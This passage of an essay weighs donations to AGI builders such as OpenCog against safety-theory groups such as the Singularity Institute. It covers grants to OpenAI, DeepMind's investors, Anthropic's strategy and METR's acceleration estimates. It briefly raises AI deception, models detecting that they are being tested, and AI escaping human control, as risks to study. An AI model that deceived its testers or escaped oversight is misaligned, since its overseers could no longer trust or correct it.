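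Yudkowsky's central prediction concerns the first system strong enough to defeat people, so direct evidence for or against it would arrive too late to use. Good results on weaker systems should therefore reduce a donor's concern only gradually. They should count most when they involve problems he expected to appear late, such as deception, and when the model could not detect that it was being tested.

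## What one more grant changes, for good or ill

A donor who has made up his mind about theory and working systems still has to ask what his own money would change. Grantmakers call the difference between what happens with a grant and what would have happened without it the grant's counterfactual impact. This impact may be far smaller than the work the grant pays for, because somebody else might have funded the same work a month later. It may also be larger, as when a private donor's $45,000 gift to OpenCog in 2014 released about $400,000 from the Hong Kong government. A full estimate would still subtract whatever good the government would otherwise have done with that money.

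People disagreed about whether another grant to OpenCog would do good or harm. One reader of Goertzel's 2010 budget was glad he lacked the money, believing that any progress on a system that could improve itself would bring the end of the world a little closer. If so, a gift to OpenCog would be worse than no gift, however well Goertzel spent it.

### What $100,000 would have bought

Goertzel wanted $5 million a year for OpenCog, so the $100,000 in Kruel's question would have covered 2 percent of one year's budget. At Goertzel's average cost of $130,000 per person per year, it would have paid one engineer for about nine months.

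The Singularity Institute was much smaller. In February 2011 its staff told Karnofsky that it spent around $500,000 a year, so the same gift would have covered about 20 percent of its spending. Yudkowsky earned around $80,000, Vassar $60,000, the chief operating officer Amy Willey $50,000 and Salamon $36,000. The visiting fellows programme cost another $15,000 a month, mostly for room and board. Together these items account for about $406,000 a year. The Institute had taken in between $500,000 and $700,000 over the previous year, including $250,000 from Peter Thiel.

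The gift appears to make ten times as much difference at the Institute mostly because the 20 percent is a share of what the Institute actually spent, while the 2 percent is a share of what Goertzel wished he could spend. OpenCog had money for only a handful of people. If that meant five people at his average cost, its actual budget was $650,000, and $100,000 would have been 15 percent of it. The Institute had larger ambitions too. Its staff thought a project to build a friendly AI could one day cost several million dollars a year, and $100,000 would be only a few percent of that.

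Even a real gap would prove little, because 2 percent of one project is worth more than 20 percent of another if the first project is more than ten times as valuable. A new gift also pays for whatever the organisation does next, not for a share of the work other donors have already funded. Charity evaluators therefore ask about room for more funding, meaning how much additional useful work an organisation could do with extra money.

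When Karnofsky asked the Institute's staff what they would do with more money, they said they had no immediate plans for it. They were considering upgrading the place where they lived and worked, and they liked to keep a small surplus for conferences and possible hires. Vassar also had an idea for a "Persistent Problems Group", a panel of experts to interpret the academic literature on subjects such as diet, though it might not be part of the Institute. A donor who admired Yudkowsky's mathematics might therefore have funded a review of nutrition research. The gift might also have funded nothing new, if it only added to the surplus or led Thiel to give less the following year. By December, however, the Institute did want $100,000 and was having trouble raising it.

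OpenCog had plenty of jobs to fill, but nine months of one engineer's time is an awkward amount, so the money would have been best spent on a former colleague who already knew the software. If CogPrime needed most of its parts before it showed much intelligence, one more engineer would have made little visible difference. The gift's main value was probably a small chance that this person's work would lead to Goertzel's "AGI Sputnik".

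### Which research should come first

A donor can use room for more funding to judge how much extra research he can buy, but not whether the world is better off having it sooner. In his 2002 paper *Existential Risks*, Nick Bostrom argued that people probably could not block a dangerous technology permanently, but might still influence the order in which technologies arrive. He recommended slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, such as vaccines and sensors against biological weapons. He called this "differential technological development". Applied to research, it is usually known as differential progress.

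Suppose AGI is 15 years away and a good theory of how to make it safe is 20 years away. The world will then spend 5 years with AGI and no theory. A grant that brings AGI forward by a year lengthens this period to 6 years, while a grant that brings both forward by a year leaves it at 5. A grant shortens the period only if it brings the theory forward by more than it brings AGI forward.

Goertzel could accept all of this and still ask for money, because he expected the theory to come from studying early AGIs. If he was right, the theory could not advance without AGI advancing too. The Institute's supporters thought that theorists could work separately, and some of its staff were wary of publishing anything that might help people build an AGI. Bostrom's principle rules out the argument that OpenCog's work must be protective because its founders had good intentions, but it does not settle which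 side was right.

### A simple model

The good and the harm from a grant can go into one formula:

net change = q·s − a·(h − b)

- q is the chance that the grant changes the outcome of the research.
- s is the safety gained if it does.
- a is the number of months by which AGI comes sooner.
- h is the harm from each month of lost preparation.
- b is the benefit from each month of earlier arrival.

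The last two and s need a common unit. Here, 1 stands for the lives of everyone now living, so an s of 0.05 means the chance of human extinction falls by five percentage points.

Nobody knows the true values, so the following ones are invented. Take q = 0.001, s = 0.05, a = 0.01 (about seven hours), h = 0.002 and b = 0.001. The result is

0.001 × 0.05 − 0.01 × (0.002 − 0.001) = 0.00005 − 0.00001 = +0.00004,

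so the grant does some good. Now raise h to 0.010 and leave everything else alone:

0.001 × 0.05 − 0.01 × (0.010 − 0.001) = 0.00005 − 0.00009 = −0.00004.

The same grant now does as much harm as it previously did good. The change from good to harm comes at h = 0.006.

If h is 0.002 a month, losing a year of preparation adds 2.4 percentage points to the chance of extinction, and if h is 0.010, it adds 12. The higher value cannot hold for long, because a little over eight years of preparation at that rate would remove even a 100 percent risk. It could hold for the last year or two before AGI, when researchers would be able to study nearly finished systems. The value of b is roughly what Goertzel's argument about the harm of delay implies, since about 0.00065 of humanity died each month around 2010 and he also wanted protection from other technologies.

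The groups that competed for the donor's money disagree about different parts of the formula:

| Position | Disputed term | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Fund OpenCog | h − b | Preparation is worth little without a system to study, and delay costs lives |
| Fund friendly AI theory | h | The theory is difficult and late, so every lost month matters |
| Fund several teams | a and s | Somebody will build AGI anyway, so careful teams mostly take the place of careless ones |
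| Wait for results | q | Nobody has shown that a grant to this group has any particular chance of helping |

If b is larger than h, as Goertzel's argument suggests, bringing AGI forward is a gain and a donor to OpenCog faces no trade-off. A donor to theory can avoid the dispute if his grant does not speed up AGI. With a at zero and the same q and s, his grant is worth 0.00005 whatever h is. To match that, a grant to OpenCog would need a q of 0.0012 at the lower h and 0.0028 at the higher h, compared with the theorist's 0.001. So the more a month of preparation matters, the more OpenCog has to outperform theory at producing useful knowledge about safety.

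The value of a depends on how important one thinks OpenCog was. Around 2012 a LessWrong reader guessed that AI researchers worldwide were putting in at least 10,000 person-years a year. If every person-year counts the same, nine months of one engineer's work would bring AGI forward by about 40 minutes, and the grant would be net positive even at the higher h. But Goertzel could hardly use this defence, because he believed a year of work on CogPrime was worth far more than an average year of AI research. Anyone who thinks OpenCog was likely to succeed has to accept a larger a as well as a larger q, and there is little reason to fear the project if it was hopeless.

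Taken literally, a net change of 0.00004 means about 280,000 lives saved or lost for $100,000. Karnofsky's distrust of arguments from tiny probabilities applies to the alarming result as much as to the hopeful one. No one could tell a q of 0.001 from a q of 0.0001, yet with the lower figure even the first example turns slightly negative. The formula is useful for finding where two people disagree, but it is too imprecise for either of them to use in deciding where to give.

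It also has no separate term for who builds AGI. People who think this matters have to include it in q and s, by arguing that money can make the leading laboratory more careful. Since 2010, several donors and investors who feared AGI have made that argument and put far more than $100,000 into developing AGI.

### DeepMind's first investors

DeepMind's early investors included Thiel and Jaan Tallinn, both of whom also gave money to the Singularity Institute. By most accounts, DeepMind's founders met Thiel through the Institute's 2010 Singularity Summit. If so, the Institute helped one of the most successful companies in the field find funding, even though it was trying not to hasten AGI. It would therefore be too generous to assume that no gift to the Institute hastened AGI.

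The case for investing in DeepMind was that people worried about AGI would have a relationship with those building it and some influence over them. It isn't clear that the influence lasted. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the founders obtained a promise of an ethics board, but Google never publicly named its members. The early investors had sold their shares and no longer had a formal say.

It is also not obvious that their money moved AGI forward much. AlexNet, the turning point for deep learning, came from university researchers in Toronto who did not depend on such backers. A stronger criticism is that DeepMind's success produced a rival. Elon Musk, who had invested in DeepMind partly to keep an eye on it, helped found OpenAI in 2015 because he did not want Google to control the technology alone. Both laboratories promised to be careful, but OpenAI then had to keep up with DeepMind.

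### Open Philanthropy's $30 million for OpenAI

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended granting $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a nonprofit. Its grant to MIRI that October, described in *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*, was one eighth as large and also covered three years.

After OpenAI asked about money for safety research, Open Philanthropy proposed a partnership in which Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and, with one other director, oversee its safety and governance work. According to Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017), the case for the grant depended more on this partnership than on what OpenAI would do with the money. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and to argue for research on alignment, for serious study of future policy problems and for good basic research.

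Open Philanthropy said the grant was unusually large because of timing. It expected that, if transformative AI came within 20 years, OpenAI would have far more influence over events than any group that worked only on reducing risks. It also found it very hard to plan more than ten years ahead, so it preferred a close relationship with a leading laboratory to a bet on one line of research. OpenAI also had other large donors, so it would not depend too heavily on this one.

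The argument is coherent, and the forecast behind it was good, since OpenAI did become extraordinarily important. But the published reasoning discusses only the grant's possible benefits for safety (q·s in the formula) and doesn't estimate whether $30 million would bring AGI sooner (a).

The omission matters because the sum was large for OpenAI at the time. OpenAI said in 2024 that it had raised roughly $135 million in donations as a nonprofit, so Open Philanthropy's $30 million was more than a fifth of the total. Open Philanthropy's share shrank quickly from 2019, as Microsoft invested $1 billion. We can scale up the invented values to get a rough idea of what the board seat had to achieve. If $100,000 moves AGI forward by 0.01 months, $30 million moves it by 3. At the lower value of h, the harm is 3 × 0.001 = 0.003, and the partnership needed at least a 6 percent chance of reducing the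 risk of extinction by five percentage points to offset it. At the higher value, the harm is 3 × 0.009 = 0.027, and the chance had to be at least 54 percent. A reasonable person could believe that a seat on the board of a leading laboratory had a 6 percent chance of reducing the risk that much, but a 54 percent chance is very hard to believe.

Open Philanthropy said it would ask whether the partnership had concretely changed what OpenAI did. Outsiders have little evidence of whether it did. Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021, and Helen Toner, who had previously worked at Open Philanthropy, joined it that year. In November 2023 she was one of the directors who dismissed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Most of the staff threatened to leave, Altman returned within days, and Toner lost her seat. The directors had the formal power to overrule Altman, but they could not sustain his dismissal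 against employees and investors who wanted him back.

Research from those years gives a better idea of what safety work at the frontier can do. In June 2017 Paul Christiano, Dario Amodei and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method for training a system from people's choices between pairs of its actions. They wanted a way to teach goals that nobody can write down, which was the difficulty Goertzel had raised with friendly AI theory. The paper appeared so soon after the grant that the money probably did not cause it. Five years later, OpenAI used a version of the method to train ChatGPT to follow instructions and hold conversations. The technique made language models easier to control and much easier to sell. A funder who had paid for it as protective research would also have paid for a good part of the commercial race that followed.

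Hoffman criticised the grant in *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, soon after it was made public. He doubted that OpenAI and DeepMind were working on problems relevant to superintelligence. If they were not, he argued, OpenAI would attract attention and money that could have gone to groups such as MIRI, and would make it harder for them to raise funds in the long run. His prediction about money has not come true for AI safety as a whole. Philanthropists now spend many times more on it than in 2017, in large part because of the success of language models. Theoretical work like MIRI's has gained less from this than work on the models themselves, so Hoffman may have been right about the groups he had in mind.

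Open Philanthropy also disclosed that Amodei and Christiano, both OpenAI researchers, were its technical advisers and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. These ties made a close partnership easy to arrange, but they also meant that some of the people best placed to judge OpenAI for Open Philanthropy worked there.

### Anthropic and the race to the top

Dario and Daniela Amodei left OpenAI with several colleagues and founded Anthropic in 2021. Tallinn led its first large investment round, of $124 million, and Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune finances Open Philanthropy, also invested. In 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX provided most of a $580 million round. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, gave heavily to causes linked to effective altruism. People who said they were worried about AI therefore supplied a large part of Anthropic's money in its first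 two years.

Amodei's defence of the company is essentially a theory of what that money changes, which he calls the "race to the top". He argues that if a leading company shows it can build AI responsibly, its competitors come under pressure to do the same, and that this works much better when the company is at the frontier. In October 2026 he set out the argument at length in a reply to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, listing nine decisions from the past year that he said had made AI safer and cost Anthropic business. Constantin (2026) describes one of them in *I take responsibility*. Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February but did not release them generally until June, when it had better protection against their use in cyberattacks. Amodei thought the delay had probably lost the company a good part of a lead of several months.

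The other decisions included strict filters against biological weapons, support for California's AI safety law SB 53 and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. Several of these are real sacrifices, but they mostly limit how people use the models. Anthropic could also keep developing its next model while it delayed the release of Mythos. In the formula, the delay is evidence for s but almost no evidence about a.

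Calvin's own list was mostly about how fast Anthropic was moving and the restraint it had abandoned. As Mowshowitz (2026) summarises it in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the company had made deals for $500 billion of computing power, was spending heavily on computing to speed up AI research, and had dropped its unilateral commitment to slow down or stop when it could not show that the risks were acceptable. Calvin also quoted the company's comment that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei answered that the spending was ordinary business and that the company needed the flexibility, but he accepted that it could have handled three of the nine items better.

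The comment about second place shows the difficulty with the strategy. If influence requires being at the frontier, each gain by a competitor is a reason to go faster, and a company that believes this will find it hard to say when it would stop. Mowshowitz, who writes about AI and is often critical of Anthropic, thinks a company can be the best of the available options and still fall short of what the situation requires. Being the best option is enough for a donor choosing among laboratories, but the shortfall matters more to a donor deciding whether to fund a laboratory at all.

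### The statement against Anthropic

On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. *The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses Anthropic of racing to be first to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control. It also says the company uses its reputation for safety to attract investors, employees and the public, has quietly weakened its safety pledges, and has lobbied for rules that serve its own interests. It concludes that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company".

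The signatories include the computer scientist Judea Pearl, Nate Soares of MIRI and Geoffrey Irving, whose organisation Resolution is funded by Coefficient Giving. Paul Rosenbloom, a co-creator of the cognitive architecture Soar, signed too. More than 1,000 people had signed by November 24, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The offering went ahead and raised over $81 billion, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion.

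The number of signatories is weaker evidence about acceleration than it looks. *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they also include accelerationists, who want AI built as fast as possible. One of them is Guillaume Verdon, who founded the e/acc movement and whose objection was presumably not that Anthropic was going too fast. The whole group shares a distrust of a company that, in the words of Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, "convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good".

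The statement also includes no comparison with a world without Anthropic. According to its introduction, Anthropic's rivals are racing too, and they would presumably continue if the company closed. A narrower version of the charge is stronger. People gave Anthropic money, and often their careers, because they expected it to be more careful than other companies. If it drops the commitments that made it more careful, the expected gain in safety falls while its contribution to the race stays the same. The formula's result can then change sign even if h stays the same.

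Anthropic does not seem to have answered the statement directly, though Amodei's October reply to Calvin covers some of the same ground. In September, a spokesperson responded to a departing researcher who had accused the company of "gambling with our lives". City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports the spokesperson as saying that Anthropic had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry and had always been open about the risks. That may well be true, but it is a comparison with other companies, so critics who object to the race itself can accept it and still want Anthropic to slow down.

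### How much faster Anthropic is going

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, has tried to measure how fast Anthropic is improving its models. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR thinks Anthropic is improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not be surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times.

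The estimate relies largely on an index that combines many benchmarks. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on it have grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and one that included every developer's models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI's help with the research caused perhaps 80 percent of the current speed-up.

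Readers cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could accelerate other developers. The redactions may be prudent, and by justifying them this way Anthropic admits that what one laboratory learns can speed up the rest.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes from METR's report that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its own safety policy. The policy defines this as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, with AI as a plausible cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's July models were already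 past an early-warning threshold, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low. Cotra notes that in the week of METR's report, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. She adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. A donor who believed that would have to put h near the top of its range and would have very little time to fund anything.

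METR's figure compares Anthropic with its own past, so it can't serve as *a* in the formula. A donor who backed the company in 2021 needs to compare the world with Anthropic to the world without it. Amodei's remark about a lead of several months is a better starting point. If the next laboratory is only a few months behind, removing Anthropic would directly delay the most advanced models by about that long. Any further effect would come from rivals who moved faster because they were competing with Anthropic or who learned from its work. That indirect effect could easily be larger than the direct one, but nobody has measured it.

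There is also disagreement about the cause of the speed-up. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy more computing power for their experiments, and that METR's 80 percent gives AI some of the credit that belongs to the computers. He uses a model in which progress is proportional to

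(research labour)^0.55 × (computing power for research)^0.45.

Doubling both labour and computing power doubles progress, while doubling labour alone multiplies it by 2^0.55, or about 1.46, which is less than half the increase from doubling both. Tadepalli concludes that AI's own share of the acceleration is below 50 percent, and that this favours laws restricting computing power for AI research.

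If he is right, much of the present acceleration comes from something only very large investors can buy. Anthropic's public offering alone raised about 810,000 times Kruel's $100,000. A donor who put $100,000 into an AGI laboratory today would hardly bring AGI forward and would not get a board seat, but the same money could support a theorist for most of a year.

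## How the argument is conducted and how an outsider can judge it

Most people who could give $100,000 to a theorist or an AGI project cannot check the theorist's proofs or the project's design. They have to judge by how the advocates argue, who agrees with them, and what the advocates have got right before. This is hard even for readers who are well informed by ordinary standards. In the LessWrong thread about Goertzel's answer to Kruel, such readers could not agree on what the answer was evidence for.

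### What a founder's recommendation is worth

Kruel concluded from the reply that the Singularity Institute was not the only way to work towards a good outcome and that it should cooperate more with other AGI projects. One reader retorted that anyone who took a founder's view of his own project as objective truth was welcome to fund the reader's project too. Kruel answered that the Institute was open to the same suspicion. He had a point, since the appeal Louie posted for the Institute that December said it had been working on its problem "longer than anybody".

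A small calculation shows how little such praise is worth. If one project in ten deserves funding, and 95 percent of founders with a good project would recommend it, but so would 90 percent of founders with a bad one, then the chance that a recommended project is good is

(0.10 × 0.95) / (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.90) ≈ 0.105.

The recommendation has raised it from 10 percent to 10.5 percent. If a founder had sent the donor to a rival, that would have been much stronger evidence. The reply supports Kruel's first lesson only weakly. It shows that an experienced researcher who knew the Institute preferred another route, but not that the route was any good. Without evidence that it was, there is no reason to think cooperation would help.

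One commenter sympathised with Kruel's difficulty. Yudkowsky and Goertzel each thought his own approach was the best and the other man incompetent or harmless, and Kruel did not know enough to judge their arguments. LessWrong mostly favoured Yudkowsky, but that might just be groupthink. When the commenter asked for a solution, somebody replied that people can do well without understanding a subject only in a few situations, such as when they have a trustworthy authority or can learn by trial and error. There was no proven authority, because nobody had yet shown that he could bring about a good future with AGI, and a fatal experiment cannot be repeated. The reply is slightly too gloomy, because a donor can watch whether an organisation keeps its smaller promises.

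Wei Dai, a regular contributor to LessWrong, returned to the problem in May 2012 in *Strong intutions. Weak arguments. What to do?* Goertzel had ended his dialogue with Muehlhauser by calling intuition the "puppet-master" of reason, on his own side as well as the Institute's. Dai suggested that bystanders estimate how reliable each side's intuitions are, based on how they arose, how many people share them and how accurate earlier ones were, and then combine the two positions, giving more weight to the side with the more reliable intuitions.

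With invented numbers, let one expert put the chance of disaster at 90 percent and the other at 5. A donor who trusts them equally arrives at 47.5 percent. One who trusts the optimist nine times as much gets

0.1 × 0.90 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.135,

or 13.5 percent, which is still a lot. Mixing does not help with errors that both experts share, however. Goertzel and Yudkowsky had both devoted their careers to the idea that AGI was achievable and enormously important, so both could be wrong in the same direction.

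Their early forecasts suggest that they were. A comment under Dai's post pointed to Goertzel's account of running an AGI company with more than 100 employees during the dot-com boom, when he thought he was close to success. In 2001 Yudkowsky expected his own small group to build an AI that would surpass people between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. Such mistakes are a reason to discount both men's confidence, but they do not refute any particular argument about danger. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, a later post about how much weight his estimates deserve, had this problem. Its author later wrote that a second version would either defend the overall claim about deference more explicitly or drop it.

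### Who has to prove what

In his 2012 dialogue with Muehlhauser, Goertzel pointed out that the Institute paid people to write and philosophise full time, yet still had no rigorous argument that a superintelligence with a stupid goal was possible. One reader objected that the burden of proof should fall on anyone who claims that great intelligence favours particular goals, and that the Institute's side had made it sound as if it had something to prove by naming and defending an "orthogonality thesis". Another reader did argue for such a claim, on the grounds that evolution and game theory favour cooperation.

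Commenters had a similar dispute under Muehlhauser's *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute*. One said it was an extraordinary claim that the Institute was exceptionally good at using money to reduce extinction risk, and asked for extraordinary evidence. Yudkowsky warned against confusing large consequences with improbability. Global warming has very large consequences, he argued, but standard physics predicts that carbon dioxide will trap heat, so nobody should demand unusually strong evidence for it. Another commenter suggested that people who ask for extraordinary evidence often mean that a big, novel claim has made them suspect a scam, and they want evidence that it isn't one.

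Much of the confusion clears up if one asks what the speaker wants. A claim that AGI is dangerous needs evidence in proportion to how surprising it is, whatever is at stake. A request for money needs evidence that the recipient can do something about the danger, since a donor can't choose a climate charity from the physics of carbon dioxide alone. The reader was right to ask the Institute for that evidence. As Goertzel said, a demand that other people stop their work needs even more justification.

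### Reading lists, famous names and working code

Kruel complained that when he told people on LessWrong that they were not sceptical enough, they sent him a link to a post about why scepticism can be bad. Goertzel got the same response when he asked for the argument behind the "Scary Idea". Sending a critic to a whole body of work is much less fair than sending him to a passage that answers his objection. Muehlhauser put the length of the Sequences, Yudkowsky's main series of posts, at more than a million words, which would take about 67 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Few people will spend that long unless they already like what they are reading. Karnofsky had read most of the Sequences and still found no clear reply to his objections.

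OpenCog's developers could be just as unhelpful. When a reader asked what new insights the project had, one of them mentioned forthcoming books and a wiki, then said he could not comment without knowing how familiar the reader was with OpenCog. A paragraph about cognitive synergy would have been a better answer.

Another reader told Kruel, as a short cut, that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson and the mathematician John Baez found Yudkowsky's ideas worth discussing, while Goertzel did not seem to have any. Someone replied with links to two of Goertzel's ideas, GOLEM and coherent aggregated volition. Using this short cut also means treating interest as agreement. When Aaronson (2012) recommended Yudkowsky's writings to a correspondent, he added that he did not always agree with him. He did not think AI had a single "key" and certainly did not expect anyone to find one soon.

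Goertzel also appealed to other thinkers' authority. In his essay for IEET, he listed Robin Hanson, Nick Bostrom and Ray Kurzweil as people who knew the Institute's views well but did not accept the Scary Idea. Four years later, Bostrom published the best-known academic case for taking that idea seriously. The Institute's supporters cited Kurzweil and Peter Thiel, but Karnofsky found no public statement in which either man endorsed friendliness theory, and he thought, based on their talks, that they disagreed with it.

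An endorsement is stronger evidence when the endorser has studied the particular claim, supports it publicly and gains nothing by doing so. Moshe Looks came closer to meeting these conditions than most. He had invented MOSES, one of OpenCog's main components, and then gone to work at Google. According to a comment under Muehlhauser's reply, Muehlhauser said that Looks had become quite concerned about safety and supported the Institute. But donors heard this third-hand, and they did not learn from it what Looks thought of the Institute's research.

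It is reasonable to ask a project that promises a working machine for working code. When the programmer in the 2011 thread said OpenCog would not run without Novamente's private software, the developers replied that the core had never needed private code and that they had released all the major features by the end of 2009. He then explained that he had downloaded the code in November 2009 and had not asked the mailing list for help. Two developers apologised for their tone, and he said he would love to support the project. He posted as Louie, the name on the Institute's appeal that December, so he was probably the Louie Helm who became its director of development in September. Instead of relying on either side, a donor could have paid an independent programmer to spend a day trying to install the software.

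Yudkowsky complained that meeting such requests achieved nothing, since OpenCog's code and Goertzel's professorship had won over hardly any of the Institute's sceptics. This is a fair criticism of people who name a condition and then ignore it when someone meets it. But both the code and the credentials were Goertzel's. Sceptics who asked for them probably wanted evidence that the Institute's own thinkers could produce something that worked or that experts respected, and funding Goertzel, who had long opposed those thinkers' ideas, did not provide it.

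### The Holocaust and somebody's grandmother

After Goertzel published his 2010 budget, one commenter told him that anyone who goes ahead with building an AGI without being 100 percent sure it is safe is "committing the Holocaust". Goertzel thought the commenter was probably not directly affiliated with the Institute, but others made a similar point in milder terms, in public and by email. He replied that someone who avoids creating beneficial AGI because of speculative worries is "killing my grandma", since advanced AGI would surely help to cure diseases. He then suggested "You don't have to kill my grandma to avoid the Holocaust!" as a slogan, though not very seriously.

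Both accusations rest on assumptions about how likely AGI is to kill people or save them, which is the question in dispute. They also equate misjudging a risk with murder. The Holocaust was deliberate, whereas an engineer who underestimates a danger does not intend the deaths. And nobody can meet a standard of 100 percent certainty, including those who want to wait, because waiting has risks too, as Goertzel's version at least made clear.

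The rhetoric also put pressure on bystanders. Kruel wrote that it distressed him to hear that whole galactic civilisations might depend on his money, and that he could neither refute the argument nor ignore it. Another reader thought that telling the public your opponents' products may destroy the world was classic marketing by fear. That suspicion may be a good reason to look for independent evidence, but it does not make the warning false.

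Moral criticism is more useful when it concerns conduct that outsiders can check, such as a broken promise or a concealed loss. The Institute did fairly well in this respect when it reported the 2009 theft. According to one of the people involved, its board knew the report would be embarrassing but went ahead, partly because such thieves tend to move from charity to charity until one of the charities speaks up. Muehlhauser knew of another charity that had lost more and told nobody.

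### Four better practices

Muehlhauser gave his 2012 dialogue with Goertzel a better chance than most exchanges between the camps by starting from a list of points of agreement. He later told readers of his work with Hibbard that Goertzel and Wang had both agreed to the list. The dialogue didn't change Muehlhauser's or Goertzel's mind on the main questions, and Muehlhauser ended it after four months because he thought it had stopped producing much, leaving Goertzel the last word. But each admitted in public that his own side lacked a rigorous argument. They also traced one disagreement to Bostrom's phrase "wide range", which Goertzel thought would have to be something like "nearly all feasible" goals to support the conclusion.

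Even so, readers misunderstood it. A popular comment wrongly attributed to Goertzel the belief that any AGI would end up friendly. A commenter on Dai's post suggested that such debates need a translator, a third person who understands one side's intuitions and can explain them to the other.

Before publishing *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky showed a draft to several people, including Kruel and the Institute's Muehlhauser. Karnofsky reported that Muehlhauser agreed the complaints were either correct or ones the Institute had never clearly answered, and he counted this in the Institute's favour. He also said that better achievements and endorsements could change his mind. He promised to read up to 50,000 words of authorised replies, and the Institute sent him 13,940.

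Muehlhauser listed the Institute's changes since September 2011, including a donor database, monthly progress reports, staff worklogs and having several people check the bank accounts. When a longer-serving colleague commented that these improvements would have been impossible without more money, Muehlhauser disagreed. He wrote that many had cost very little and that much of the list came straight out of a beginner's guide to running nonprofits. When he phoned the Institute's advisers, most of them said that nobody there had ever asked for their advice before. He added that as an intern in April 2011 he had felt uncomfortable suggesting that people donate, because he could see the Institute from the inside. These admissions go against an executive's interest, so they deserve much more weight than a founder's praise. They also describe the Institute at about the time Kruel was asking his question.

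The third practice was to look at the accounts. Brandon Reinhart (2011), in *SIAI*, went through the Institute's tax filings for 2002 to 2009. He had no connection with the Institute and had never donated to it, but he disclosed that he had already pledged to pay for somebody's place at its rationality camp. His main findings were:

- The Institute had taken in more than it spent in every year except 2008, but its reserves would not cover a year of operation.
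- Three people gave $323,000 in 2007: Peter Thiel ($125,000), Robert Zahra ($123,000) and Brian Cartmell ($75,000).
- The 2009 filing disclosed that year's theft.
- The opening balance for 2006 was $70,179 too low, apparently because of an accounting error. Later filings had the expected figures, so no money was missing.

Reinhart also wrote that he had expected to find that the Institute and its Singularity Summit both lost money, that the Institute relied on many small donations, and that Yudkowsky earned about $70,000. He concluded that he had been wrong on every count, although the salary was only slightly higher than he had expected. The 2009 filing showed $95,000, but Yudkowsky explained that the payroll company had included a month of his 2010 pay. Reinhart decided to give more than he had pledged.

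Reinhart's audit is a good model for an amateur because he used public documents and anyone could check his figures. It shows that the Institute was not squandering its money, but tax forms cannot show whether the research was any good. He recognized this, and his list of next steps included finding out how donors could verify the research's value.

The fourth practice, publishing the reviews behind a grant, partly achieved that. When Open Philanthropy funded MIRI in 2016, it published its reviewers' doubts along with its own reasons for the grant, so a donor who found the doubts more convincing could decide not to fund MIRI.

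### Four tests, applied to 2011

Donors who cannot assess CogPrime or decision theory can still ask what a project predicts and by when, what it will finish in the next year or two, what informed people with nothing to gain think of it, and what result would make the team give up. In 2011 the answers were roughly these:

| Test | OpenCog | Singularity Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Dated prediction | Full human-level AGI in 2019–2021, according to its roadmap | No date for a theory of friendliness |
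| Near milestones | A book in early 2012 and version 1.0 of the software at the end of that year | A new website and more papers |
| Informed people with no stake | Other AGI researchers respected the work but were less enthusiastic than Goertzel, by his own account | Some philosophers valued its decision theory, but few academics rated its research highly |
| Condition for giving up | None stated | None stated for the research as a whole |

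OpenCog was the easier project to test, which is to its credit, but it missed its targets. The book came out two years late, and 2021 passed without human-level AGI. Some readers had doubted the plan from the start. One put the chance of meeting the roadmap's date at about 12 percent, and another compared the plan to announcing a proof of a famous open problem in mathematics. An OpenCog developer replied that the work should not take more than about 20 years "given adequate funding". That condition makes the forecast almost impossible to refute, because a team that fails can always say it had too little money. A donor should ask how much funding would be adequate. Goertzel had at least given a figure for his artificial toddler.

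The Institute made fewer predictions, so it risked less. One of its researchers, Carl Shulman, did offer a rule of sorts for abandoning work when he said that a friendly AI team should be able to drop any design it could not show to be safe. But this rule concerns dangerous designs, so work on a harmless theory could have continued indefinitely without making progress.

Neither project did well enough to justify a large unconditional gift from a donor relying on these tests alone. A small gift tied to a definite product would have been easier to defend. That product could have been OpenCog's 1.0 release or, for the Institute, a proper write-up of Yudkowsky's decision theory. By May 2012 the Institute had hired the philosopher Rachael Briggs to prepare that write-up for a leading journal. Her paper would let other specialists judge the theory, and the donor could then read their assessments.

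The tests favour work that produces results quickly. A sound theory may take decades to prove its worth, and a donor who applied the tests strictly would give up on it too early. This is a reason to give informed outsiders' opinions more weight when the research is theoretical, but not to excuse a project from all four tests.

### The dispute over interpretability in 2025

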